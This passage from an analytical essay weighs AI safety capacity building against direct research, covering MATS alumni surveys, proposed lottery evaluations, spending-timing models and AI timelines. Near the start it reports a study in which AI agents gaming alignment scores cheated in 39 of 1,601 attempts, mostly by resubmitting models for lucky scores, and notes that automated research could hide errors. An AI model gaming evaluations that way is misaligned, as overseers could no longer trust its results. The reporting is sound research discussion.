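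Chen and colleagues guarded against agents that improved the score without improving the behaviour. Each agent had to do well on three to five tests, and the final score was a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. If a method closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third, its ordinary average would be 60%, but its final score would be zero. The researchers also hid one test from the agents and rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

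The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten behaviours. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also did better for almost every behaviour in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke the model. But when agents worked towards only one test, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. Similarly, the training programme above improved its success rate without adding more people to the field.

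The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the behaviours, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' lead may be due to feedback as much as to their ability.

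The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from confirmed cheating.

Longtermists care most about what this implies for later, more capable systems. In an early test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This is encouraging, but the gap in ability between the two models was small. Sonnet 5 was also working towards the same kind of test that produced the final score, so the result is weaker evidence than success on a hidden test would be.

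Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that they did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days. Others may be too new for anyone to have written a test for them, or too rare for a test to catch. A model that does something disastrous once in 10 million uses has a 99.9% chance of not doing it in 10,000 trials.

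Harder kinds of alignment research may not offer such clear scores. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that important parts of the work are hard to supervise. If automated research fails to find a way to align the next system, people will know they have a problem. It is more worrying if the research looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, because developers would then believe they had aligned the system when they had not. More experiments like those Chen and colleagues ran would reduce this danger only if someone first worked out what to test for.

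The experiment is still much better evidence than longtermists have for most of their work. It shows that researchers can get fast and fairly reliable feedback on known failures in present systems. The feedback is good because of what they measured, and would be equally good whichever phase Cotton-Barratt put the research in.

### What would settle the dispute

Funders could test some of the claims that supporters of capacity building and supporters of direct work disagree about. Before making a grant of either kind, they could write down what they expect to happen after one, three and ten years, both with the grant and without it. When several applications looked equally good and there was money for only some, they could choose between them at random. The rejected applicants' results would then show roughly what the funded applicants would have achieved without the money.

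If predictions about direct projects were accurate after one year but no better than guesses after ten, that would be a reason to keep more resources flexible. If recruits in funded training programmes ended up in the same jobs as similar people whom the programmes had turned away, funders relying on the quick feedback that Levin described would have missed a failure. A few dozen grants might not be enough to detect modest effects, so several funders would probably have to combine their results.

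AI researchers could run a similar test each time a company releases a new model. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict a new model's failures using only what people knew about earlier ones. Human researchers could also publish their own predictions before each release, including which existing fixes would stop working. If their predictions stayed accurate as models became more capable, people would have more reason to trust that today's safety research will help with later systems. But even a long record of accurate predictions might not carry over to the first model capable of causing a catastrophe, if that model behaved very differently from earlier ones.

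Evidence about forecasts over longer periods will take much more time to collect. According to Muehlhauser, the ideal study would test different methods on many long-range forecasts and take at least ten years to produce each set of results. Tetlock published his first results in 2005 and further evidence on the long-range forecasts in 2023. If transformative AI arrives within a decade, a study that began today might finish too late to help.

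None of these studies would measure Tarsney's r or show how anyone's work affected the year 3000. After ten years, two funders could agree on every result and still disagree about a project with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, because only one of them is willing to act on such chances.

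## Does capacity building deliver?

Funders of capacity building can at least ask recruits how they came to their jobs. The answers show that many people in AI safety went through programmes that longtermist donors paid for. It is much less clear how many of them would have entered the field anyway, and the multiplier argument depends on that number.

### What people say influenced them

In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team surveyed a few hundred people about their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the respondents were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to. Some worked at AI companies or at technical, policy and capacity-building organisations, while others were starting their careers.

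One part of the survey asked respondents to list the four most important influences on their career path, without suggesting any answers. Answers included "my partner" and "inherent curiosity". In 2023, 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. The table gives the four most common answers, then two organisations that train researchers.

| Influence | Respondents who listed it (of 329) | Share |
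|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early author on AI risk | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

A quarter of respondents named the same kind of student club, which would be unlikely if careers were too chaotic for anyone to influence on purpose, a possibility Bergal had considered. The survey is good evidence that these programmes matter to people, but several weaknesses make it hard to say how much.

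The team found its respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity building, so people whom those organisations had influenced were probably easier to reach. If 40% of the field would list a funded programme, and those people were twice as likely as everyone else to receive the survey, the share among respondents would be:

(0.4 × 2) ÷ (0.4 × 2 + 0.6) = 57%

A random sample of 329 people would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The error in this example could be much larger, and collecting more replies in the same way would not reduce it.

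Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy was asking, which may have brought its grantees to mind. Some may have wanted to be kind to an organisation that had funded them or might later. Bergal says her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but she gives no corrected figure.

Even an honest respondent may not know what would have happened without a programme. Bergal collected accounts from people she considers impressive, and they describe effects of very different sizes. Max Nadeau believed in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but did not know that anyone was working on making it safe until he met the AI safety community at Harvard. Catherine Brewer guessed that knowing people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety led her to take it seriously perhaps six months sooner. Julian Hazell said he would probably have ended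 up in AI governance anyway, though a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. All three now work at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

These differences greatly affect the multiplier argument. In the earlier worked example, a successful recruit added an average of 18 years of work, while someone who would have arrived six months later anyway adds about half a year. Both could truthfully list the same university group among their top four influences.

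The survey also missed people who tried the field and left, so it can't show what share of university group members went on to relevant work. The 82 respondents who listed these groups could have come from 400 members, about one in five, or from 40,000, about one in 500. This difference matters to funders because members who leave also take up time and money, and some may leave with a lower opinion of AI safety.

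The 2023 answers mostly describe what influenced people between 2020 and 2022. Bergal warns against treating them as current evidence about particular programmes, though she thinks many of these influences are still strong.

The team was already relying on similar evidence in 2022. Claire Zabel wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* that enough people doing promising work had said the team's grantees helped them get into that work. Partly for this reason, her team began spending less time evaluating grants and more time creating new opportunities to fund. It committed about $17 million in 2019 and $60 million in 2021, and by 2025 it was giving away over $150 million a year.

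Zabel thought the size of the budget was a poor guide to impact. She guessed that the best tenth of her team's grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, and worried that the team would favour projects with impressive numbers. Counting how often people list a programme is little help in judging impact, because a brilliant researcher and a mediocre one each count once.

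### What MATS graduates do next

Training programmes can follow their own graduates, which avoids relying on people who are already in the field. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, which means preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) worked on capabilities, meaning work that makes AI more powerful.

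The 78% in alignment is uncertain because about 85 alumni did not reply. If none of them worked on alignment, the true share would be about 36%, and if all of them did, it would be about 90%. Other counts suggest that the reported figure is roughly right. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay examined more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, though he called the result preliminary. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a recruitment post, gives the same share for MATS alone.

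Most graduates therefore seem to stay for at least a few years, which addresses one worry about wasted training. But they had chosen to apply to an AI safety programme, so many would probably have stayed in the field without it. MATS found that 30% of its alumni would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. These alumni clearly valued the programme, but they also seem the most likely to have found another way into the field.

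When MATS asked alumni about their publications, 78% said these "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines people who thought this only slightly likely with people who were nearly sure of it. 10% said MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The founder of Timaeus, a research organisation, thought that its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year. One graduate who would not have gone into technical research without MATS was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

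Commenters on Bergal's post gave different ratios of safety jobs to capabilities jobs. One used the 2024 survey's figures of 49% and 1.4%, a ratio of 35 to 1. Another, who called MATS graduates "our alumni", said the ratio was 8 to 1 in MATS's long-term career data.

The higher ratio depends on a single person. In a correction to its report, MATS listed three graduates who had chosen "capabilities" as their kind of work, two of whom answered too late to be included in the statistics. Including all three lowers the ratio to about 12 to 1. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The other was helping startups that aim to make AI safer, so perhaps only two belong in that category.

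The lower ratio, 8 to 1, is hard to check because the commenter did not say how many alumni the data covered or how MATS had classified their jobs. It would fit the recruitment post if about 80% of alumni worked on safety and 10% on capabilities. If those shares held for all 446 fellows MATS had trained by then, about 45 would be working on capabilities. The 8 to 1 ratio is therefore plausible, and a better figure than 35 to 1 for weighing the programme's harms.

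A newer survey by MATS, from the third quarter of 2025, does not settle the matter. It drew replies from 123 alumni, and MATS treats the results as an upper limit on its impact because successful graduates were more likely to reply. Of 18 people from the latest cohort, 94% are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company, so either the categories overlap heavily or the data contain mistakes. Professional connections and a stronger CV also rank above new skills in the written conclusions, but skills rank first in the accompanying count.

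### Would new researchers do more good as organisers?

Bergal claims that many of the people who barely meet the hiring bar at AI safety organisations would do more good in capacity building, but the surveys did not measure this. Bergal looks for people who are entrepreneurial, socially skilled, good at operations or good at explaining the subject, so the advice would not suit every researcher.

She gives no rigorous comparison with direct work, but part of her case may be that researchers are easier to replace than founders. If a new researcher would do 100 units of good and the runner-up for the job would do 90, hiring the new researcher adds only 10. The same person would do more good by starting a training programme worth 30 units, if nobody else would have started it.

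By the same reasoning, some training programmes are less valuable. A programme that produces one more good applicant for a job with a strong runner-up also adds only about 10 units. It is hard to argue both that new researchers should leave research because others could replace them and that the field should train many more people to do the same jobs. Bergal's claim is more convincing for programmes that find people employers could not otherwise hire.

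Bergal also argues from experience. When she joined Open Philanthropy in 2021, she divided her time between grants for technical safety research and for capacity building. She then moved to capacity building full-time, partly because she thought that team was several times more impactful, maybe ten times. She now thinks the opportunities in technical research look significantly better than they did in 2021, so the old comparison is a poor guide to the present gap. Hazell agrees with her and would move "a decent number" of people from research and policy into capacity building. Shlegeris said that a rule of thumb against joining MATS in its early days would have turned out badly wrong. But MATS was unusually successful, and someone choosing a new project cannot know whether it will do as well.

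### What AI safety is short of

Research training programs have plenty of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review (Żurek, 2026), reported that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that 2,000 to 2,500 people would still complete one in 2026. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, which made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list (MATS, 2026).

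A long queue of applicants suggests that persuading more students to apply will achieve less than it once did, unless the programmes also grow. There may still be too few excellent researchers, since most of the applicants may not be ready. Growth takes experienced mentors, and MATS has about 100 of them for its 120 or so fellows. If each mentor spent three hours a week on a twelve-week programme, together they would spend 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work, which they could have spent on their own research.

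Among the places where she sees a shortage, Bergal singled out Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that was looking for a chief executive, and Kairos, which runs research mentoring and supports university groups. Levin said the field was full of projects that needed a founder or a couple more great hires. One reader of Bergal's post wrote that much capacity-building effort was already shifting towards operations staff, managers, recruiters and communicators.

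Kairos is a good example of a group with plenty of money but few staff. It had only three staff in January 2026 and raised $50 million that year. It had kept its team small by choosing programmes that could add participants at little cost. One of these, the remote mentoring programme SPAR, grew fivefold, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people in the next round. Money helps such a programme expand, but people still have to find mentors and judge the quality of the research.

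Another commenter on Bergal's post thought that people avoid starting capacity-building organisations because it does not feel like a real career. They suggested a kind of insurance that would pay $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years to promising people who tried, failed and could not find another decent job. It would cost at most $300,000 per person, and the commenter expected most people to find work within a few months. If they were right, a funder that is short of founders rather than money could try this fairly cheaply.

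Funders also say they are short of people to choose grants. In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog 2026) that dozens of philanthropists were hoping to give away tens of billions of dollars. By Bergal's figures, her team's 11 staff, about a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers, each gave away around $14 million in 2025. At that rate, giving away $20 billion over five years would take roughly 290 people, almost nine times as many AI grantmakers as Coefficient Giving has. Larger grants would reduce the number, since a $10 million grant does not take ten times as long to assess as a $1 million grant.

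In 2022, Zabel also said that a shortage of grantmakers limited how much her team could give, and that committed longtermists' time was scarcer than money. Either the shortage has lasted for years, or grantmakers tend to see their own work as the bottleneck. Employers could provide better evidence by publishing how long each kind of job stays vacant and how much worse they thought the second-best candidate was than the best. According to all these reports, good managers, founders and grantmakers are harder to find than junior researchers or money, but the reports come mainly from people who are trying to hire them.

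### Whether capacity building does harm

Some recruits may do worse than achieve nothing and make a catastrophe more likely. One commenter argued that this has already happened on a huge scale because, loosely speaking, efforts to get people to worry about existential risk led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies count, capacity building has probably done much more harm than good, though the commenter was not sure they should count.

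Bergal replied that anyone who blames capacity building for speeding up the AI companies should also credit it with the whole movement that works on catastrophic risks. She thinks that without the movement, people would face the same dangers with less understanding and less useful time to prepare. She also doubts that slower AI development would have given society much more time to improve in ways that reduce the risk. These are judgments about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Someone who thinks the companies brought dangerous AI forward by ten years could agree that capacity building deserves both the blame and the credit, and still disagree with her conclusion.

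Her argument about future recruits is stronger. Companies and investors with no special interest in catastrophic risk now put enormous resources into AI, so a few more capabilities researchers make less difference than the early founders did. This would be true even if capacity building had done great harm in the past.

Another commenter used invented numbers to show why a programme might help even if half of its graduates worked on capabilities. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the safety group grows by 50% and the capabilities group by only 5%. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. That is an improvement if the ratio is what matters, but it could still be harmful if the extra capabilities research brings dangerous AI closer before the additional safety research is ready.

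The commenter who gave the 8 to 1 ratio for MATS graduates thought the break-even point was probably closer to one new safety researcher for every hundred in capabilities, though one for every ten would not be a crazy estimate. MATS is far above break-even on either figure. But the commenter offered no calculation, and the estimate assumes that people with safety jobs make AI safer. A third commenter questioned this assumption, because techniques that make current models better behaved may also help companies build and sell stronger ones, yet fail on systems much more intelligent than people. Some of the harm might then come from graduates counted as working on safety.

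Sam Bankman-Fried caused a different kind of damage when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. In Open Philanthropy's survey the following year, seven people still listed FTX's charitable foundation among their top four influences. They may have been right about its effect on their careers, but a survey of people doing useful work doesn't account for the customers' losses.

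A few very harmful recruits can outweigh a large number of good ones. To take an invented case, suppose 99 recruits in every 100 each do 1 unit of good and the remaining one does 200 units of harm. The average effect of a recruit is then:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01

The programme does harm overall, yet there is a 37% chance that its first 100 recruits include nobody harmful (0.99¹⁰⁰). Its organisers could have an excellent record and believe they were doing good. Real programmes may not be like this, but if they were, their success stories would look much the same. Bergal bases her judgment that the benefits have outweighed the harms on her broad knowledge of the groups involved.

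Oliver Habryka thought it plausible, though not obvious, that capacity building had done more harm than good if the AI companies are counted among its results. But he thought counting them would also mean counting some large benefits. People concerned about AI had built a long public record of taking the problem seriously for altruistic reasons, and others now turn to them to understand what is happening. He said this might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI.

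Habryka's main complaint was that some capacity building undermines what other capacity building has achieved. He expects programmes to do harm if they mostly move people into places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and to do good if they put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. He said he could predict fairly confidently which kinds of programme would do good or harm, but that no single sentence could fully explain how.

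Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, so his rule favours work like his own. The rule is still more useful than an average judgement of everything called capacity building. A funder could apply it to parts of a programme, for example by supporting fellows who will publish independent tests of AI systems but not those who plan to join a company's pretraining team. Bergal agrees that people can be sceptical of some capacity building and enthusiastic about the rest, and suggests judging each project by its effects on a specific group of people.

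### How to measure the difference

Even a large majority for growth over research in Tremlett's January 2026 poll of EA Forum readers would be weak evidence, because many voters joined as a result of earlier growth and none saw how the decade would have gone otherwise. In *Propose a debate topic*, a forum thread from the same month, EdoArad suggested making a different question less about the community's choices by asking about the next $100,000. The same change would improve Tremlett's question, because researchers can test what the next $100,000 spent on recruitment achieves.

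The most direct test would be to fill some places on a training programme at random. MATS could admit its 60 strongest applicants as usual and then draw lots among the next 120 for its other 60 places. Funders could likewise choose at random between equally good grant applications.

MATS might lose little by using a lottery to choose among applicants of similar quality. It reports that application information explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three earlier cohorts. A coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. The comparisons with mentors' ratings include only admitted applicants, so they probably understate how well MATS can tell strong applicants from weak ones across all 2,200 applicants, but its ranking near the cutoff may still be close to arbitrary.

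One cohort would be too small to detect a modest effect. If 50% of the lottery losers and 60% of the winners went on to do useful safety work, researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than six cohorts of 60 winners, so it would be better for several programmes to run lotteries at the same time and combine the results. If the programme raised the share to 70%, about 90 people in each group would be enough.

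Some applicants who lost the lottery would probably join another fellowship, since Clay found that over 10% of fellows did a second one. The lottery would then measure how much better MATS is than the next-best option, and that difference could be small even if fellowships as a whole have a large effect. To learn what recruitment adds when people have no close substitute, funders could choose 80 universities without an AI safety group and start groups at a random 40. They would then compare how many people from each set of 40 entered the field, including people who never joined a group.

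Researchers would also have to check whether the winners only took jobs that other people would have filled. For example, graduates of two universities might normally fill five safety jobs each. If one university gets a group and its graduates then fill seven jobs while the other's fill three, the field still has ten people, even though the gap of four looks like a success. Employers could help by recording, when they make each hire, whom they would have chosen otherwise and how much worse they expected that person to be.

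The study should follow everyone in both groups, whether or not they answer surveys, and record jobs in AI capabilities as well as AI safety. Reviewers who don't know who won the lottery should rate each person's work. The researchers should decide in advance what counts as success and as serious harm, although even a large study could easily miss a harm as rare as Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud.

A lottery also would not measure the effect on the strongest applicants, who would get places regardless. These applicants may matter most, as around 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. The result would still help a funder decide whether to pay for another 60 places, because those places would go to people near the cutoff.

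Following 770 people at $500 each would cost $385,000, about 0.25 per cent of what Bergal's team gave away in 2025. The wait is a bigger problem. If the first lottery took place in early 2027 and researchers looked at people's work eighteen months after the programme, the first results would come in late 2028.

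## How much time is left

Lottery results in late 2028 will help funders only if there is still time to act on them. Every investment in capacity carries the same risk, because the community may not be able to use the people it trains or the money it saves before transformative AI arrives. The risk depends on how soon that might happen and how fast the community's resources grow.

### Growth against the deadline

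The simplest timing model needs only two numbers, and the ones used here are illustrative. Suppose a community's resources grow by 15% a year, and each year there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives and makes anything unspent worthless. Waiting a year multiplies the expected value of the resources by:

1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035

Waiting is therefore 3.5% better than acting now. If the yearly chance is 20%, the result is 1.15 × 0.8 = 0.92, and the community should act now. The two options are equal at a yearly chance of about 13%.

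Growth of 15% a year is in line with effective altruism's past growth. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, puts that growth at 10% to 25% a year.

If the yearly chance of the deadline arriving never changes, waiting is better when resources double before the deadline's median date, the date by which it is as likely as not to have passed. At 15% growth, resources double in about five years. A yearly chance of 10% puts the median 6.6 years away, so the community should wait, but a chance of 20% puts it 3.1 years away, which is too soon for waiting to be worthwhile.

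This model's weakness is that its answer is always all or nothing. If waiting is better this year, it is better next year too, so the community never acts. After ten years in the 10% case, the community would have four times the resources, but there would be a 65% chance that the deadline had already passed.

### Why a mixture can beat both extremes

A community usually funds its best projects first, so doubling its spending does less than twice as much good. To allow for this, suppose the good done in a year equals the square root of the amount spent, so that four times the money does twice the good. The community has a budget of 1 and can spend it this year or next. If it spends a share x now, the expected result in the 10% case is:

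√x + 0.9 × √(1.15 × (1 − x))

This is highest when x = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9² × 1.15), or about 52%.

| Plan | Expected good |
|---|---|
| Spend everything now | 1.00 |
| Spend everything next year | 0.97 |
| Spend 52% now and the rest next year | 1.39 |

The mixture does best because it funds the best projects of both years. The exact split matters little, since an equal one does almost exactly as well. Raising the yearly chance from 10% to 20% reversed the answer in the first model, but here it only raises the best share to spend now from 52% to 58%.

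*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a formula for a fund that can spread its spending over any number of years, which goes back to work by Frank Ramsey in 1928:

share to spend each year = (rη − r + δ) ÷ η

Here r is the growth rate, δ is the discount rate (in this case the yearly chance of the deadline), and η measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. In the square-root case (η = 0.5) with 15% growth, the fund should spend 5% a year if the yearly chance of the deadline is 10%, and 25% if it is 20%. If η is 1, the growth rate doesn't matter, and the fund should spend a share each year equal to the yearly chance of the deadline.

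These models apply to the two phases only if "spending" means direct work and "saving" includes anything that makes the community's resources grow, such as recruitment.

### Work for an early or a late arrival

Cotton-Barratt named the two phases in 2022. Seven years earlier, his paper *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone then thought the later dates much more likely. But only people working in 2015 could prepare for an early arrival, while many more would have time to work on the later problem. Since extra work has diminishing returns, an hour on the neglected early problem might do more good.

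Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and used the medians. An early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as a late one. People could see about 1.5 times as well what would be useful for it. The later problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. The value of early-focused work relative to later-focused work was therefore:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

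This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do. His second model assumes that work on each problem attracts more work, which attracts more in turn. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The later one had received about three times as much, so the result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the later problem. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models, and concluded that work for a late arrival was useful mainly for attracting more work.

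The figure of ten is based on answers from five people, which ranged from 1.4 to 30. The first result depends heavily on whose answer is used, and could be anywhere from 0.46 to 9.9.

The probabilities are out of date. If early and late arrival are now equally likely, the results rise to 15 and 3, and the early problem takes priority in both models. But the amount of past work has changed too. If most of the recent research suits an early arrival, the later problem may now be more neglected, and it could still take priority in the second model.

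### Waiting for a better moment

The economist Philip Trammell has argued for much longer delays. He discussed philanthropists who invest for centuries on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). US shares have returned over 7% a year for the past hundred years. At that rate money doubles about every decade and grows roughly a thousandfold in a century.

Trammell also expects later donors to know more. A donor two hundred years ago could not have known that bednets prevent malaria. And if the future is long, the present is unlikely to be the moment when money can do the most good.

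This case weakens as the fund becomes more likely to lose its value through war, trustees who abandon its purpose, or a catastrophe. If the yearly chance of that is 1%, a dollar invested for a century has an expected value of about $375. If it is 10%, the expected value is about three cents. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few decades has to use a yearly chance much closer to 10%.

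When to spend also depends on other donors. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) pointed out that a patient donor's spending affects when less patient donors spend. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) found that in the simplest settings the patient donors spend nothing early and the impatient ones spend nothing later. Trammell thought, for example, that patient donors should leave COVID-19 to governments and impatient philanthropists, who were already willing to fund the response to a crisis whose damage would mostly come within a few years.

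A donor can accept most of this and still spend soon. Trammell advises waiting for a more pivotal moment, and many longtermists think that moment will come with transformative AI. A fund run on that view would have to pay out within years or decades.

### A spending plan for AI safety

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who decides each year how much to spend on safety research and how much on influence over AI developers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. In the model, unspent money grows, research slowly becomes outdated, and influence loses half its value in under three years.

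More research and influence raise the chance of a good outcome along an S-shaped curve. The first efforts achieve little, later ones achieve a lot, and the last ones achieve little again. The best plan has the highest chance of success, averaged over the dates when AGI might arrive. The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
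|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year. AGI's arrival date makes the biggest difference when the problem is hard. If AGI is close, the funder has to spend quickly, but if it is far off, saving may be the only way to afford enough work to reach the point where additional work helps most.

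Cook chose the inputs after thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". Several are now out of date. For arrival dates, he noted a median forecast of 2040 on the website Metaculus. He estimated that effective altruists had $32.3 billion, including $17 billion that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange collapsed the following month. He also estimated that the movement's money was growing by about 20% a year, but the same calculation without Bankman-Fried gives about 7%.

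Of these corrections, an earlier arrival date favors faster spending, while less money and slower growth favor slower spending because of the S-shaped curve. Halving the starting money also lowers the chance of success from about 32% to 22%, even with the best possible plan.

When Cook later allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, the best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year, well below 35% but still above what funders were spending. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) also estimated how much it matters to be wrong about the date. A funder who wrongly expected a medium wait would gain 40% by switching to the best plan for a short one. A funder who made the opposite mistake would gain only 20% by correcting it, so in this model it is safer to err towards spending early.

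This doesn't show that longtermists should do more Phase 2 work, because community building can count as spending on influence. An alternative model in the same report comes closer to that question. In it, the community has a growing stock of people, skills, money and trust, and can use some of it up on direct work that soon loses its value. The model suggests using up to about 3% of the stock each year if the median is 2040 or 2050, and 5% to 10% if it is 2030.

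In this alternative model, the community does the most direct work after the single most likely date for AGI. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this very counterintuitive and wondered whether it was a reason to reject the model. Direct work peaks this late because capacity grows by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%, which is faster than the chance of AGI falls after its most likely date. A community that can't sustain such growth should start its direct work earlier.

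### What forecasters expect

When Ord recommended more capacity building in 2014, he used forecasts with medians of 2040 and 2050 for human-level AI. Some forecasters now expect it much sooner, and Ord discussed their estimates in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. One of the earliest predicted dates comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years.

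Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research organisation Epoch AI, expects a much longer wait.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
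| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions rather than real disagreement. The forecasts also overlap. Kokotajlo puts an 80% chance on a range from 2027 to some time after 2050, which includes every median in the table.

If resources grow by 15% a year, they double in five years. By the simple model's shortcut, Kokotajlo should then favour acting now, because his median is four years away, while Ord should favour waiting, because his is 12 years away. If resources grow by 7% a year, they take about ten years to double, and Ord's case for waiting is much weaker.

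But the shortcut assumes a constant yearly chance, and Kokotajlo doesn't. He gives a 28% chance that AI of this kind arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. With 15% annual growth, the expected value of resources saved until early 2033 is 4% lower than if they were used today, but the expected value of resources saved until early 2037 is 9% higher. The small chance of a long wait is enough to change whether saving is better, and the median alone doesn't show that chance.

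### Planning for a broad range of dates

Ord concluded that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed experts disagree and most of them are very uncertain. He gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years and a 10% chance of taking more than a hundred. He thought it would be a mistake to wait for this uncertainty to clear up, since it probably won't until transformative AI is upon us.

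Ord used writing a book as an example of slow work. It takes about five years to plan a book, find a publisher, write it, publish it and wait for people to act on it. Ord once thought there was no longer time to write another, but he now gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. A new book would therefore keep 80% of the expected value it would have without a deadline, so it needs to be only 1.25 times as good (1 ÷ 0.8) to match work that takes effect immediately.

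Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 50% to 63% chance that the book comes too late, so it would have to be 2 to 2.7 times as good as the alternative. That is a demanding standard, but some projects may meet it. Ord said that a person's best option is quite often several times better than their second best. He guessed that options needing five to ten years would still be the best choice about half the time once people accounted for the deadline.

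Much of the slow work on his list is capacity building, including founding a research field, building a community and training students. Giving What We Can, which he launched with MacAskill in 2009, now has more than 10,000 members. He had also worried that AGI might be too close for *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, to be worth writing, but he was glad that he wrote it. These projects show how much slow work can achieve when there is time for it, but they are weaker evidence about how much time remains, because anyone looking back from 2026 already knows that AGI did not arrive first.

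Ord wanted governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for the possible early arrival of transformative AI. He noted that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today. But he suspected that people already working on transformative AI were neglecting projects that take five years or more.

He also warned against plans that depend on the details of today's world. By 2035 the leading AI companies, the technology and the US government could all be different. A campaign to persuade one company's current managers might lose its value, while a trained policy researcher could adapt.

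One reader of *Broad timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that work aimed at an early arrival of AI usually remains useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. This difference could matter more than which arrival is more likely. In an invented example, there is a 30% chance that AI comes early. A safety project does 10 units of good if AI comes early and 7 if it comes late, while a new degree programme does none if AI comes early and 10 if it comes late. The project does 7.9 units on average and the programme 7, even though a late arrival is more than twice as likely. If the project did only 5 units in the late case, the programme would do more good on average.

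### Who should plan for which date

Taylor and MacAskill asked how much good people could do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and called this "leverage". They did not factor in how likely each date is, so anyone using their results has to add that.

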